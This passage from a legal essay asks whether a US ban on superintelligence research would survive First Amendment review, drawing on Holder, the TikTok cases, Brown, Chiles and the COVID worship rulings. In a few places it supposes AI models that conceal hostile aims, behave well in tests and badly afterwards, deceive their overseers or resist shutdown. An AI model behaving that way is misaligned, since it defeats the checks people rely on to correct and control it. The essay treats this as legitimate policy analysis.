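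The government might do better by adapting the finding that terrorist groups do not separate their peaceful work from their violent work. Congress could find that AI developers cannot separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones, because a single training run may produce both. If so, even well-meant research would bring superintelligence closer. Judges might well accept this finding, which resembles the 1996 finding in form, but it would establish only that the research leads to superintelligence. The government would have to show separately that superintelligence is likely to escape human control.

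### Deference for a domestic ban

In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court explained that *Holder* was unusual because its analysis relied on the deference due to the executive's evaluation of the facts in national security and foreign affairs. The Court then cited a case about violent video games in which it had applied strict scrutiny and refused to defer to a legislature's view of disputed psychological studies. The government would want a court to see an AI ban as a security measure like the one in *Holder*, while the developer would describe it as an ordinary domestic law based on contested science.

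Some of Roberts's reasons for deference apply well to AI. The effects of a new model are hard to assess in advance, and legislators trying to prevent extinction cannot wait for proof that it will happen. Protecting the population from being killed is also a matter of national security in any ordinary sense.

His other reasons apply less well. The government knows things about foreign terrorist groups that judges do not, because the groups are secretive and much of the information comes from intelligence. But a court can subpoena an American AI company and hear testimony from its engineers, who may know more about its models than any official does. A judge who has heard them explain their work will be less inclined to defer to the government's interpretation of it. Restricting the company's research also doesn't affect relations with allies unless other countries are involved.

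Congress could tie an AI ban to international cooperation. Roberts relied on a congressional finding that fighting terrorism requires such cooperation. If the ban carried out a treaty with China, a court would probably defer to a president who warned that exempting American companies would wreck the agreement. But the court would be deferring only on the diplomatic consequences, and the developer could still demand evidence that superintelligence threatens anyone's life.

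Congress and the executive branch might also disagree about a ban, whereas in Holder they agreed on the law. If Congress passed a ban over the president's veto, or if federal agencies had publicly called the risk small, the government might struggle to find an official willing to sign an affidavit like McKune's. A developer challenging the ban would quote any such agency statements.

Roberts's reservation about domestic organizations is the most direct obstacle. The Court declined to say that Congress could ban the same support for a domestic group, and it did not limit this reservation to nonviolent groups. A company that has attacked no one should have a stronger claim than a violent group. Its lawyers could also cite *United States v. Robel* (1967), as Breyer did. In that case, the Court struck down a law that barred members of Communist groups from working in defense facilities, even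 though Congress had passed it to protect national security. Roberts distinguished *Robel* as a case about mere membership, so it would not settle a dispute over AI research, but it shows that the Court has rejected a security measure aimed at Americans at home.

Courts would therefore probably give a domestic ban on AI research some deference, but less than the law in *Holder* received. The case would help least with a ban on publishing papers, because they are independent speech, which Roberts excluded from the ruling. A training ban would largely avoid that problem, because a company can train a model in its own data center without publishing anything. To defend a training ban, the government would still need evidence that the danger is real, as it had in *Holder* with McKune's list of bombings and assassinations.

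## The TikTok case: a law upheld against a harm that had not yet happened

The groups in *Holder* had already killed thousands of people, but when Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the sale or closure of the video app TikTok, the government had no proof that China had ever used the app against people in the United States. Two courts still upheld the law, and one, a federal appeals court, assumed that strict scrutiny applied. A government defending an AI ban would cite the appeals court's ruling to show that it may restrict speech to prevent a harm that has not happened yet, and the developer would reply that the case was about China.

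### Sale or closure

TikTok had more than 170 million users in the United States. An American company ran the app there, but its ultimate parent, ByteDance, had operations in China, where the law requires companies to help with intelligence work. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's US operations and separately tried to prohibit transactions with the company. Two courts blocked the prohibitions because they exceeded the president's powers. The sale order was put on hold while the Biden administration negotiated with ByteDance. When those talks failed, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act by votes of 352–65 in the House and 79–18 in the Senate.

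Under the Act, app stores and hosting companies face heavy penalties for carrying TikTok unless the president determines that a sale has ended Chinese control. The Act also bars the buyer from cooperating with ByteDance on the algorithm that recommends videos. TikTok had 270 days, until January 19, 2025, to complete a sale. It said it could not arrange one that quickly, and the government did not dispute this, so in practice the law was a ban, at least for a while.

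Challenges to the law went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, where three judges unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). Senior Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for two of them, found it difficult to choose between intermediate and strict scrutiny. The Act did not mention the subject of any video, which favored intermediate scrutiny. But one of the government's reasons for the Act was concern about what China might cause Americans to watch, and no Supreme Court case settled whether such a reason makes a law content-based. He therefore assumed that strict scrutiny applied and held that the law passed.

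### Stolen data and predicted manipulation

The government said the law served two interests, and Judge Ginsburg held that each was compelling by itself.

One of the government's aims was to stop China from collecting data on Americans, and it had a long record of evidence for that concern. China had hacked the federal personnel office, stolen financial data on 147 million people from a credit-reporting agency and almost certainly taken health data on nearly 80 million from an insurer. Chinese laws passed in 2015 and 2017 oblige companies to support the security services and give the state access to their data. TikTok's own privacy policy listed browsing history, location and keystroke patterns among the data it collected. Former employees had disclosed that staff shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could access.

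TikTok called the concern speculative. Judge Ginsburg answered that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize" and had drawn reasonable inferences from its evidence. Lawyers defending an AI ban would probably quote that phrase, but he took it from a case that was not about free speech. In *China Telecom v. FCC* (2022), the same court let regulators revoke a Chinese-owned company's authorization to operate communications lines. Judge Ginsburg also applied the phrase only to data collection, where China had already done much the same thing by other means.

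The other interest was to stop China from secretly manipulating what Americans saw on the app. The government had less evidence for this, and acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had ever made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied instead on the fact that ByteDance and TikTok's global arm had acted on Chinese demands to censor content outside China. A Communist Party committee of at least 138 employees, headed by the chief editor, operated inside ByteDance. Officials predicted that the company would try to comply if China asked it to manipulate the American app.

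Judge Ginsburg gave that prediction great weight, citing *Holder*. He found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction. He also suggested that the government might lack evidence because it could not monitor TikTok well. Courts should be careful with that suggestion, because a challenger can never rebut an alleged danger if a lack of evidence is taken as a sign that the danger is hidden. An AI developer might likewise be told that a model with no sign of hostile aims could be concealing them.

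The opinion contains limits. Judge Ginsburg called the conclusion "fact-bound" and said years of investigation by Congress and two presidents weighed heavily in the law's favor. He also relied only on the public record, although the government had submitted classified material.

### The agreement the government could not check

TikTok's best argument was that the draft security agreement it had submitted in August 2022 was a less restrictive alternative. Under the agreement, TikTok would run its American operations through a separate subsidiary, whose key managers the government would have to approve. ByteDance would have only limited access to most of American users' personal data. The American software company Oracle would inspect the source code, and the government could order a temporary shutdown in certain circumstances.

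Officials rejected the draft agreement. Under it, some data would still have gone to China, and ByteDance executives would still have directed the American business. After long technical discussions with Oracle, officials doubted that the company's review would be adequate. They also thought that China could exert influence through the app's commercial features even if someone verified every line of code. The government could have shut the app down only for certain violations, which it might have failed to notice. The agreement therefore depended on trusting ByteDance to comply, and officials did not trust it to do so.

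TikTok wanted further proceedings to contest these points, but the D.C. Circuit saw nothing for them to resolve. Both sides agreed that Oracle would review the code, for example, and disagreed only about whether that would be enough. Judge Ginsburg treated that question as a matter of judgment, not fact. He could not find that the agreement would work "equally or almost equally" well without overriding the government's assessment of the risk, and he thought that would be wholly inappropriate after more than two years of talks, dozens of meetings and scores of drafts.

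He also saw a constitutional problem in the agreement. Its shutdown power would have involved federal officials in the daily operations of a major communications platform, whereas a sale would not.

The challengers' other proposals were also inadequate. Disclosure rules can't remedy manipulation that nobody can see. A ban on collecting location and contact data would leave all other data available. Keeping the app off government employees' personal phones wouldn't protect their families or teenagers who might later work for the government.

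The challengers also said the law covered too much because it applied to CapCut, a ByteDance video editor they considered harmless. Judge Ginsburg thought the government's concerns about ByteDance justified covering all its products. He answered the complaint that other companies with operations in China also collect Americans' data by citing *Williams-Yulee* for the principle that Congress may start with its most pressing concern.

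### Whether this was strict scrutiny

In *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that the judges did not really apply the strict scrutiny they named. When a law survives strict scrutiny, he suspects the court did not apply it as vigorously as it should have. Accepting "reasonable inferences" about a conjectural risk, and declining to second-guess officials whose stated reasons might be a pretext, does not sound to him like rigorous review.

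Goldman also thinks the law fits its aim badly. A foreign power can run an influence campaign on an app it does not own, as Russia was suspected of having just done on TikTok during Romania's elections. Judge Ginsburg had emphasized that the videos on TikTok could stay the same after a sale, and Goldman asks what the sale would achieve if they did. Goldman expects the videos to change, because owners shape editorial policy, and thinks it is dangerous to let legislators choose who owns a place where people speak.

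The complaint about deference is more persuasive than the general suspicion, which goes too far because it would make every law that passes strict scrutiny evidence of a lax court. Under *Playboy*, the government has to prove that a plausible alternative would fail, but Judge Ginsburg accepted officials' doubts as proof and held TikTok's silence against the company. A more demanding court might still have upheld the law on data collection, because TikTok's own witnesses conceded that ByteDance would keep access to some protected data under the agreement. The ruling on manipulation depended much more on deference.

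### The Supreme Court chooses a milder test

Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan, the third member of the panel, would have applied intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether the law satisfies strict scrutiny. So only two judges have held that it does.

Srinivasan relied partly on history. Congress has restricted foreign ownership of radio since 1912, and regulators had recently kept Chinese-controlled companies out of American communications networks. He also thought the concern about manipulation was not aimed at any particular message. He suggested that China might even want to promote anti-Chinese videos from the United States to create a pretext for acting against the country. Under the milder test, TikTok could not win just by showing its security agreement would work equally well.

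The Supreme Court took a similar approach six weeks later in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), an unsigned opinion issued a week after oral argument. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law based on the concern about data collection alone. They concluded that Congress would have passed it for that reason even without the concern about manipulation, so they did not rule on the manipulation concern. SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland* records the vote as 9–0.

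TikTok did not seriously contest that China could misuse the data, but argued that China was unlikely to demand them because it had better ways to gather intelligence. The Supreme Court answered that legislators must often forecast events without complete evidence. It asked only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and found that it had. The Court's reasoning would help the government if a court applied intermediate scrutiny to an AI ban, since a developer could not win just by showing that experts disagree about the probability of disaster. It would help less under strict scrutiny, which the Court did not apply. The justices also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their holding and said that a law targeting any other speaker would require a separate inquiry.

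Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but had serious reservations about calling the law content-neutral. His opinion comes closest to showing how a justice might apply strict scrutiny. He found a compelling interest in keeping Americans' data from a foreign adversary, then considered the alternatives. Warning users would not protect people whose details were stored in a user's contact list. Criminal penalties for employees would not deter Chinese agents, and the software was so large and complex that investigators might never detect a violation.

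Gorsuch would not accept the government's other interest. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. He was pleased that the Court had ignored the classified evidence, because the challengers had no chance to rebut it. That could be a problem for a government whose best evidence about AI came from secret tests. Gorsuch acknowledged that predicting a foreign adversary's behavior involves "large elements of prophecy", in the words of a 1948 case. He accepted the prediction because years of study supported it, but said the Court's rushed schedule left him less certain than he would have liked.

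### What became of the law

The Biden administration said on the day of the ruling that it would not enforce the law, according to Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025). President Trump took office three days later and postponed enforcement while his administration sought a sale. In November, Techdirt's *The TikTok ‘Ban’ Continues To Be One Of The Biggest Turds* (2025) noted that the app was still widely available. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) reported a December deal to transfer much of the business, with the Chinese government's approval.

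ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake in TikTok's U.S. business, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). The Act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if owners from that country hold at least 20%. Government lawyers have since concluded that the administration may use the app again.

Techdirt, a longtime critic of the ban, thinks this history casts doubt on the original alarm. An AI developer could use it to argue against deference to the government. The judges had accepted the government's view that only a sale would address the danger, and two administrations then let the app keep running without one for most of a year. This does not prove that the danger was imaginary, because a government can neglect a real threat or trade away protection against it. But if federal agencies kept commissioning increasingly powerful models while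 the Justice Department defended a ban on building them, a judge might reasonably doubt how seriously the government took its own warnings.

### From a Chinese app to an American model

The rejected security agreement is the closest parallel to AI. Suppose Congress banned large training runs, and a developer proposed outside inspections, safety tests and a government power to shut the model down. Inspectors could not determine the model's aims from its weights. A model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and a shutdown power would help only if someone noticed the problem in time. The government could cite the D.C. Circuit for the principle that a safeguard officials cannot verify is less effective than removing the danger.

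The argument is stronger for AI in one respect. Officials feared that ByteDance would break its promises, but even an honest AI developer might be unable to confirm that its own promise was true.

Officials had spent two years testing TikTok's proposal and could explain where it fell short. If Congress banned AI training without first trying inspections or safety tests, a court would have less reason to treat its doubts about them as considered judgment. Judge Ginsburg did say that Congress need not compile the kind of record an agency would, but in that case the executive had already compiled one. The government's distrust of ByteDance also had a specific basis in Chinese law. To defend an AI ban, it would have to show separately why it could not rely on an American company or that company's tests.

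Other features of the case may not carry over. China's status as a foreign adversary mattered in every opinion, and the Supreme Court thought it might affect whether the First Amendment applied at all. An American company training a model in its own data center is not a foreign adversary, and its work has not been restricted for a century, as foreign ownership of radio stations has. The case would be a good precedent for a law against Chinese-controlled chatbots, but a ban on superintelligence would also have to cover American companies, because the technology would be just as dangerous under their control.

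The TikTok law also had the support of large majorities in both parties, after years of findings by two administrations. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no comparable history. Congress could build a record through hearings and investigations, but that would take time, and supporters of a ban believe there is little time left.

Finally, TikTok could show the same videos under a new owner, whereas a training ban would stop training no matter who owned the company. Congress could come closer to the TikTok law by banning training only until a developer proves that its system is safe. The Supreme Court counted the TikTok ban's conditional nature in the law's favor, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the sale requirement even though TikTok could not meet the deadline, because a later sale would lift the ban. But the D.C. Circuit blamed China for obstructing a sale by restricting exports of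 the algorithm. If nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligent system is safe, developers will argue that the condition is impossible to meet and that the law is therefore an outright ban.

The case offers even less support for a ban on publishing research. Judge Ginsburg emphasized that Americans could still read as much Chinese propaganda as they liked, on TikTok or anywhere else, whereas a law against research papers would suppress the content itself.

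An AI ban would also rest on more predictions than the TikTok law did. China had already stolen Americans' data on a huge scale, it had legal power over ByteDance, and TikTok held data on its American users. The government had to predict only that China would use that power. To defend an AI ban, it would have to predict that someone would build superintelligence, that people would lose control of it, and that extinction would follow. The D.C. Circuit ruling would let the government act before the last of these happened, but a judge would still expect evidence for the first two.

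## Violent video games and talk therapy: what courts do when experts disagree

The judges in *Holder* and the TikTok case accepted official predictions about terrorist groups and a foreign adversary. The Supreme Court has been much harder to persuade when a state predicts harm at home based on expert opinion. California lost a case about violent video games in 2011 because its psychological studies proved too little. In March 2026, the Court held that strict scrutiny applied in a case about conversion therapy, even though most of the medical profession sided with Colorado. A developer challenging an AI ban would rely on both rulings, because experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

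### California's studies

In 2005, California prohibited the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. The law covered games that let a player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being, if they also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offended community standards and lacked serious value. The games industry sued before the state could enforce it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2, with Justice Scalia writing for five justices.

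California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It argued that it did not need to, because the Court had let Congress make a predictive judgment in *Turner*, the cable television case. Scalia replied that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. California's burden was much higher, and because the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", he wrote, "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

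The state relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few others. Scalia noted that every court to consider these studies had rejected them. Nearly all the studies showed only a correlation, which could arise because aggressive children choose violent games. The effects were also tiny, such as children making louder noises in the few minutes after playing a violent game or, in one study, being more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore".

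Even if Anderson was right, the effects were not specific to games. He had testified in a similar case that they were about as large as those of violent television, and that researchers had found the same effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny or looked at a picture of a gun. Because California restricted none of those things, Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive" and thought this alone was enough to defeat it. The law also let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child a restricted game, which he thought was inconsistent with the claim that the games were dangerous.

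The industry already had a voluntary rating system, but a federal study found that about 20% of those under 17 could still buy games rated for older players. Scalia did not think closing that gap could justify the law. He wrote in a footnote that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced".

### The case for trusting the legislature

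Justice Breyer also applied strict scrutiny in his dissent but would have upheld the law. He considered the restriction modest, since a parent could still buy the game, and he thought the evidence was much better than Scalia did. He cited studies that followed children over time, reviews that pooled many results, and laboratory experiments that randomly assigned people to violent or nonviolent games. Random assignment is the standard way to separate cause from correlation, so Scalia's objection to the size of the effects was stronger than his objection about causation.

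Breyer acknowledged that experts disputed all of this. He listed articles on both sides and admitted that he lacked the expertise "to say definitively who is right", so he gave weight to professional bodies. In 2000, six of them, including the American Medical Association, had declared that more than 1,000 studies pointed "overwhelmingly" to a causal connection between media violence and aggression in some children. Breyer would have deferred to an elected legislature on such a technical question, and he cited *Holder*, although he had dissented from that decision a year earlier.

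Breyer had admitted that he could not say whether the studies were right, and Scalia reasoned that a judge in that position could not find that California had satisfied strict scrutiny. He made much the same point about Justice Samuel Alito, who was not "sure" that games differed from other media in a way that mattered. On this approach, a judge who remains uncertain after hearing the experts must rule against the government.

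Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because its definition of a violent game was too vague. He warned judges not to assume that a new technology is fundamentally the same as something familiar, and thought legislators might be better able to judge its effects. He also worried that the majority was demanding evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable given the nature of the phenomenon in question". A government defending an AI ban would quote that passage, but only two justices endorsed it.

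In an article on the use of social science after *Brown*, Calvert, Bunker and Bissell suggest that the majority may have set too high a standard. Smith and Fallow, who had represented the industry, welcome the demand for evidence but point out that courts vary widely in how they treat a government's empirical claims in speech cases (*High Court's Brown v. EMA Message*, 2011). The government won *Holder*, for example, on much thinner evidence.

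### Colorado's ban on conversion therapy

In December 2012, a federal judge used the "direct causal link" requirement to block a California law against conversion therapy for minors, treatment meant to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. An appeals court reversed that decision the next year, reasoning that the law regulated treatment. Courts elsewhere disagreed about whether talk therapy was treatment or speech, and the Supreme Court took up the question in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026).

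Colorado's 2019 law bars licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. It expressly allows them to offer acceptance and support, and to assist someone undergoing a gender transition. A counselor who breaks the law can be fined or lose their license. Kaley Chiles, a counselor in Colorado Springs, uses only conversation and did not object to a ban on physical methods such as electric shocks. Some of her young clients want to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with their bodies. The lower courts held that the law regulated professional conduct, applied rational basis review and ruled for the state.

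On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed by 8–1. Justice Gorsuch wrote that talking to a client is speech, whatever the state calls it. Citing *Holder*, he added that it did not matter that the law mostly covered conduct in other cases. He described *Holder* as requiring strict scrutiny, a term Roberts had avoided at the time. Colorado's law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it let Chiles help a gay client accept his orientation but not one who wanted to change it.

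The Court told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny to the ban as it applies to Chiles's talk therapy, rather than striking it down itself. Howe (2026), reporting for SCOTUSblog, thought the Court had strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

### What a professional consensus is worth

Colorado had better expert support than California. According to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling*, the American Medical Association opposes conversion therapy as unproven and potentially harmful, and more than two dozen states have full or partial bans. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, cited an American Psychological Association report that found no empirical evidence that therapy in childhood can alter adult sexual orientation. People who had undergone such therapy reported depression and suicidal thoughts.

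Gorsuch replied that medical consensus "is not static". In 1952, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. If consensus were enough to justify milder review, he argued, courts would probably have upheld a law from that era forbidding counselors to affirm their gay clients. He also cited *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the Supreme Court let a state sterilize a woman against her will, as a warning about trusting the experts of the day. The prevailing standard of care, he wrote, "cannot mark the outer boundary" of what professionals may say in future. He added that Colorado could punish a counselor without showing that anyone had been hurt, whereas a patient suing for malpractice must prove an injury.

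In that passage, Gorsuch was explaining only why expert consensus cannot exempt a law from strict scrutiny. He did not rule out using consensus as evidence once strict scrutiny applies, so a government could still cite it to help prove that a danger is real.

Jackson argued that states have always set medical standards based on current knowledge. She cited *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), an abortion case, for the principle that legislatures have wide discretion when the science is uncertain. She wrote that a legislature can amend the law if expert opinion changes.

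She was the only justice who would have let Colorado enforce its medical consensus, but her reasoning would do little for an AI ban. She thought that a law departing from the medical consensus might be a pretext for suppressing speech, and AI researchers have no consensus on extinction for Congress to follow. She also limited her argument to what professionals say while treating patients. She noted that doctors are otherwise free to challenge accepted views in papers and speeches, so her argument does not support a ban on research papers.

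Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote that a content-based law that did not favor one viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". The Court has sometimes relaxed its scrutiny of such laws when it saw no realistic danger that officials were suppressing ideas. Kagan was mainly discussing health care, but her point could affect how Congress drafts a ban on publishing. A law against publishing detailed instructions for building superintelligence, regardless of the writer's views, would have a better chance with her than one that targeted papers arguing that superintelligence is safe.

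The Center for Health Law and Policy Innovation's *This is Not Medical Advice* contrasts the decision with *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones for transgender minors, even though leading medical associations supported such treatment. Colorado lost despite having the medical establishment's support. The main legal difference was that the Court applied rational basis review to Tennessee's law, which restricted drugs, and so gave the state the benefit of the doubt about the science.

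### Back in the lower courts

On May 27, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit returned *Chiles v. Salazar* to the trial court. Judge Harris Hartz dissented because he would have considered ruling for Chiles at once. He thought Colorado's law "does not come close" to passing strict scrutiny. Because the case was so well known, he reasoned, any good scientific evidence for Colorado would probably have emerged already. He also asked why the state left clergy and other unlicensed people free to offer the same therapy, when much of the literature condemning it was about them.

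Colorado then agreed not to contest a preliminary injunction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Stipulated Order for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), signed on June 2, bars the state from enforcing the law against Chiles's talk-only counseling until the court issues a final judgment. Neither side gave up its legal arguments. The Gazette's *Judge approves injunction for Colorado Springs counselor after SCOTUS rules* (2026) reported that Colorado had meanwhile changed its definition of conversion therapy, and that the parties disagreed about the status of the law from July 1. At that point, no court had weighed Colorado's scientific evidence under strict scrutiny.

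### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

Under strict scrutiny, a genuine dispute among experts counts against the government, with a partial exception for national security cases such as *Holder*. If a court applied *Brown* to an AI ban, a developer challenging the ban could call respected researchers to testify that they consider extinction unlikely, and argue that the government's evidence leaves the question open. The developer would not have to prove that superintelligence is safe, and if the judge could not decide between the two sides, the ban would fail.

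Some of Scalia's reasoning fits AI poorly, though. He could dismiss California's evidence partly because the effects, even if real, were trivial. People dispute whether AI will cause human extinction, but nobody doubts that extinction would matter. His footnote about marginal percentage points would also be awkward to apply, because it concerned teenagers who slipped past a shop's age check. Reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save an average of about 80 million of the people now alive. A judge might doubt that figure, since no one can measure the probability reliably, but would hardly call the benefit marginal if the government could substantiate it.

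California could also have commissioned better studies and, if the Court was wrong, returned with stronger evidence. In the meantime, some children would have been slightly more aggressive. A government trying to prevent extinction can't directly test whether advanced AI would cause it, because the test might kill everyone. If a court mistakenly struck down the ban, humanity might die out before anyone could correct the mistake.

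### Whether irreversibility changes the burden

No Supreme Court majority has held that the government's burden under strict scrutiny is lighter when the predicted harm is untestable and permanent. A government lawyer would have to argue for a lighter burden using decisions about other issues.

Scalia took the rule that the government bears the burden of uncertainty from *Playboy*, where the Court had said that a mistake about which speech is protected "exacts an extraordinary cost". A lawyer defending the ban could argue that if the rule depends on the harm mistakes cause, judges should consider the harm of wrongly striking down a law as well as the harm of wrongly upholding one. In *Playboy*, wrongly striking down the law meant that some children might glimpse sexual programs on television. The lawyer's argument is reasonable, but it would extend the precedent considerably.

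In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders, and four justices asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified restricting speech. By that test, even a small chance of extinction could justify a restriction as severe as an AI ban. But in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Few judges would want to revive a test best known for being used to imprison people for their political teaching.

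Scalia had been more forgiving of missing evidence in *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about swearing on television. He wrote that nobody could run a study that deliberately exposed some children to indecent broadcasts for years, and he refused to insist on "obtaining the unobtainable". But he was reviewing an agency's reasoning under administrative law, which is much more lenient than strict scrutiny. A judge sympathetic to an AI ban could still cite *Fox* and Alito's concurrence.

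Both opinions excuse a government from producing evidence only when nobody could gather it. Researchers can test whether current AI systems deceive their overseers or resist shutdown, and they can study whether those tendencies grow as systems become more capable. A judge could accept that no one can prove in advance that AI would cause extinction and still demand good evidence on everything that leads up to it. That seems the most defensible way to apply *Brown* to AI, because California failed to prove something that researchers could have tested.

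Irreversibility has a clearer role before trial, when a judge deciding whether to suspend a law considers irreparable harm and the public interest as well as which side is likely to win. If the case looked close, the judge could leave an AI ban in force while the parties gathered evidence. In speech cases, however, the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable, so the side likely to win the case usually wins the interim ruling too.

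Courts have good reasons not to let irreversibility decide the whole case. If a worse predicted disaster always required less proof, officials could reduce the proof they needed by predicting a worse disaster. Colorado also said it was trying to prevent deaths, citing a link between conversion therapy and suicide attempts, but Gorsuch did not treat that as a reason for milder review. He wrote that censorious governments throughout history have believed their policies were essential to public safety.

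Psychiatrists were later able to abandon the view in his 1952 example, that homosexuality was a disorder, because people were free to argue against it. Jackson's answer, that a legislature can repeal a mistaken law, works only if evidence of the mistake can still come out. A ban on publishing AI research could suppress findings that would show the danger was exaggerated or that would reveal a safer way to build the technology. A ban on only the largest training runs would suppress less evidence, because researchers could still study smaller models and publish what they found.

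## COVID-19 worship limits and internet filters: an accepted aim and a failed law

California lost the video game case because it could not prove that the games did real harm. New York could show harm in November 2020, when COVID-19 had killed at least 26,000 people in the state. The Supreme Court agreed that stopping the virus was a compelling interest but still blocked the state's limits on worship. In 2004, it had kept a federal law against online pornography from taking effect, although nobody disputed the law's aim of protecting children. Judges could likewise accept that preventing human extinction is a compelling interest and still reject an AI ban.

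### Ten people in a thousand-seat church

In October 2020, Governor Andrew Cuomo designated hot spots in Brooklyn and Queens as red zones, with orange zones around them. He limited attendance at religious services to 10 people in red zones and 25 in orange zones, regardless of the building's size. The Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn and Agudath Israel, an Orthodox Jewish organization, asked the Supreme Court to suspend the caps while their lawsuits continued. The Court did so by a 5–4 vote in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020).

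In an unsigned opinion, the majority applied strict scrutiny because the order treated worship worse than other activities. Businesses that the state called essential, including acupuncturists and campgrounds, could admit any number of people in a red zone. In an orange zone, even non-essential businesses could set their own limits. A health official testified that hundreds of people might shop at one large Brooklyn store in a day.

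The majority accepted the state's aim in half a sentence, calling it "unquestionably a compelling interest". The caps failed because they were not narrowly tailored. They were tighter than the rules in many other hard-hit places, and tighter than any COVID-19 rule the Court had reviewed before. Neither group had had an outbreak since reopening. The state could also have tied the attendance limit to the size of the building. Nearly all of the 26 affected churches could seat at least 500 people, and two could seat more than 1,000.

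Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the majority had compared worship with the wrong activities. New York had closed theaters and concert halls, so it treated churches better than the places most like them. Unlike shoppers, people at religious services sit together indoors, talking and singing, for an hour or more, and the American Medical Association had told the Court that this made services among the riskiest activities. She accused her colleagues of playing "a deadly game" by second-guessing health officials. The majority found it "hard to believe" that letting more than 10 people into a 1,000-seat church was riskier than many activities the state allowed.

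An AI developer would emphasize its safety record, as the Diocese did, but the record would prove less. Outbreaks were common in 2020, so a church that had gone months without one had some evidence that its precautions worked. The absence of an AI-caused catastrophe so far is weak evidence that a system more capable than any yet built would be safe.

### How the Court stopped deferring

Six months earlier, in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), the Court had instead refused by 5–4 to block a California rule that limited religious services to 25% of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. Chief Justice Roberts, writing only for himself, said that the state had imposed similar or stricter limits on lectures, concerts and films, and that reasonable people could disagree about when to lift such limits. Quoting a 1974 decision, he wrote that officials acting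 amid "medical and scientific uncertainties" must have especially broad latitude, and added that unelected judges lack the expertise to second-guess them.

This passage would appeal to a government defending an AI ban, because Roberts treated uncertainty as a reason to trust officials, while Scalia had treated it as a reason to rule against them in the video game case. But Roberts was not applying strict scrutiny, because he did not think California had discriminated against worship. The 1974 decision, about which drug addicts could get treatment instead of prison, used rational basis review. The church was also seeking an emergency order, which Roberts thought required its rights to be "indisputably clear".

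In July 2020, the Court also refused to block a 50-person cap in Nevada. Justice Ginsburg died in September, and Justice Barrett replaced her. The Regulatory Review's *Religious Freedom or Pandemic Safety?* (2021) notes that Ginsburg had provided the fifth vote for both states, and that some commentators attribute the result in *Cuomo* to Barrett's arrival. The votes support that explanation, because the *Cuomo* majority consisted of Barrett and the four justices who had wanted to block California's rule in May.

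The opinions in *Cuomo* also give legal reasons for the change. Justice Gorsuch wrote that Roberts had justified deference because the emergency was new, and that this reasoning had "expired" as the pandemic neared its second calendar year. Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed that New York's caps were far stricter than California's or Nevada's. Even Roberts, who dissented, thought the caps seemed "unduly restrictive". He saw no need for an emergency order, mainly because the governor had by then moved the churches and synagogues into yellow zones, where they could fill half their seats.

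The California case returned in February 2021 under the same name, *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*. By then the state had banned indoor services in its worst-hit counties. The Court lifted that ban but left a 25% cap and a ban on singing in place for the time being. Roberts repeated that judges owe health officials significant deference but voted to lift the ban. Justice Alito would have ended the remaining limits within 30 days unless California clearly showed that nothing milder would work as well.

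Congress might therefore get the most deference if it passed an AI ban soon after an alarming event, as a temporary measure while experts investigated. It could not count on the same deference a year later. Gorsuch thought courts should stop deferring after about nine months of the pandemic, even though it was still killing people.

### Equal treatment for equal risks

In *Tandon v. Newsom* (April 2021), the Court turned its recent orders into general rules. California had limited both religious and secular gatherings in private homes to three households. The plaintiffs wanted to hold larger religious gatherings at home, and the Court ruled for them 5–4.

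The majority held that a law triggers strict scrutiny whenever it treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise. Two activities are comparable if they pose similar risks to the interest the government says it is protecting, whatever people's reasons for gathering. California let more than three households mix in hair salons, shops, cinemas and indoor restaurants, so it had to justify treating worship at home more strictly.

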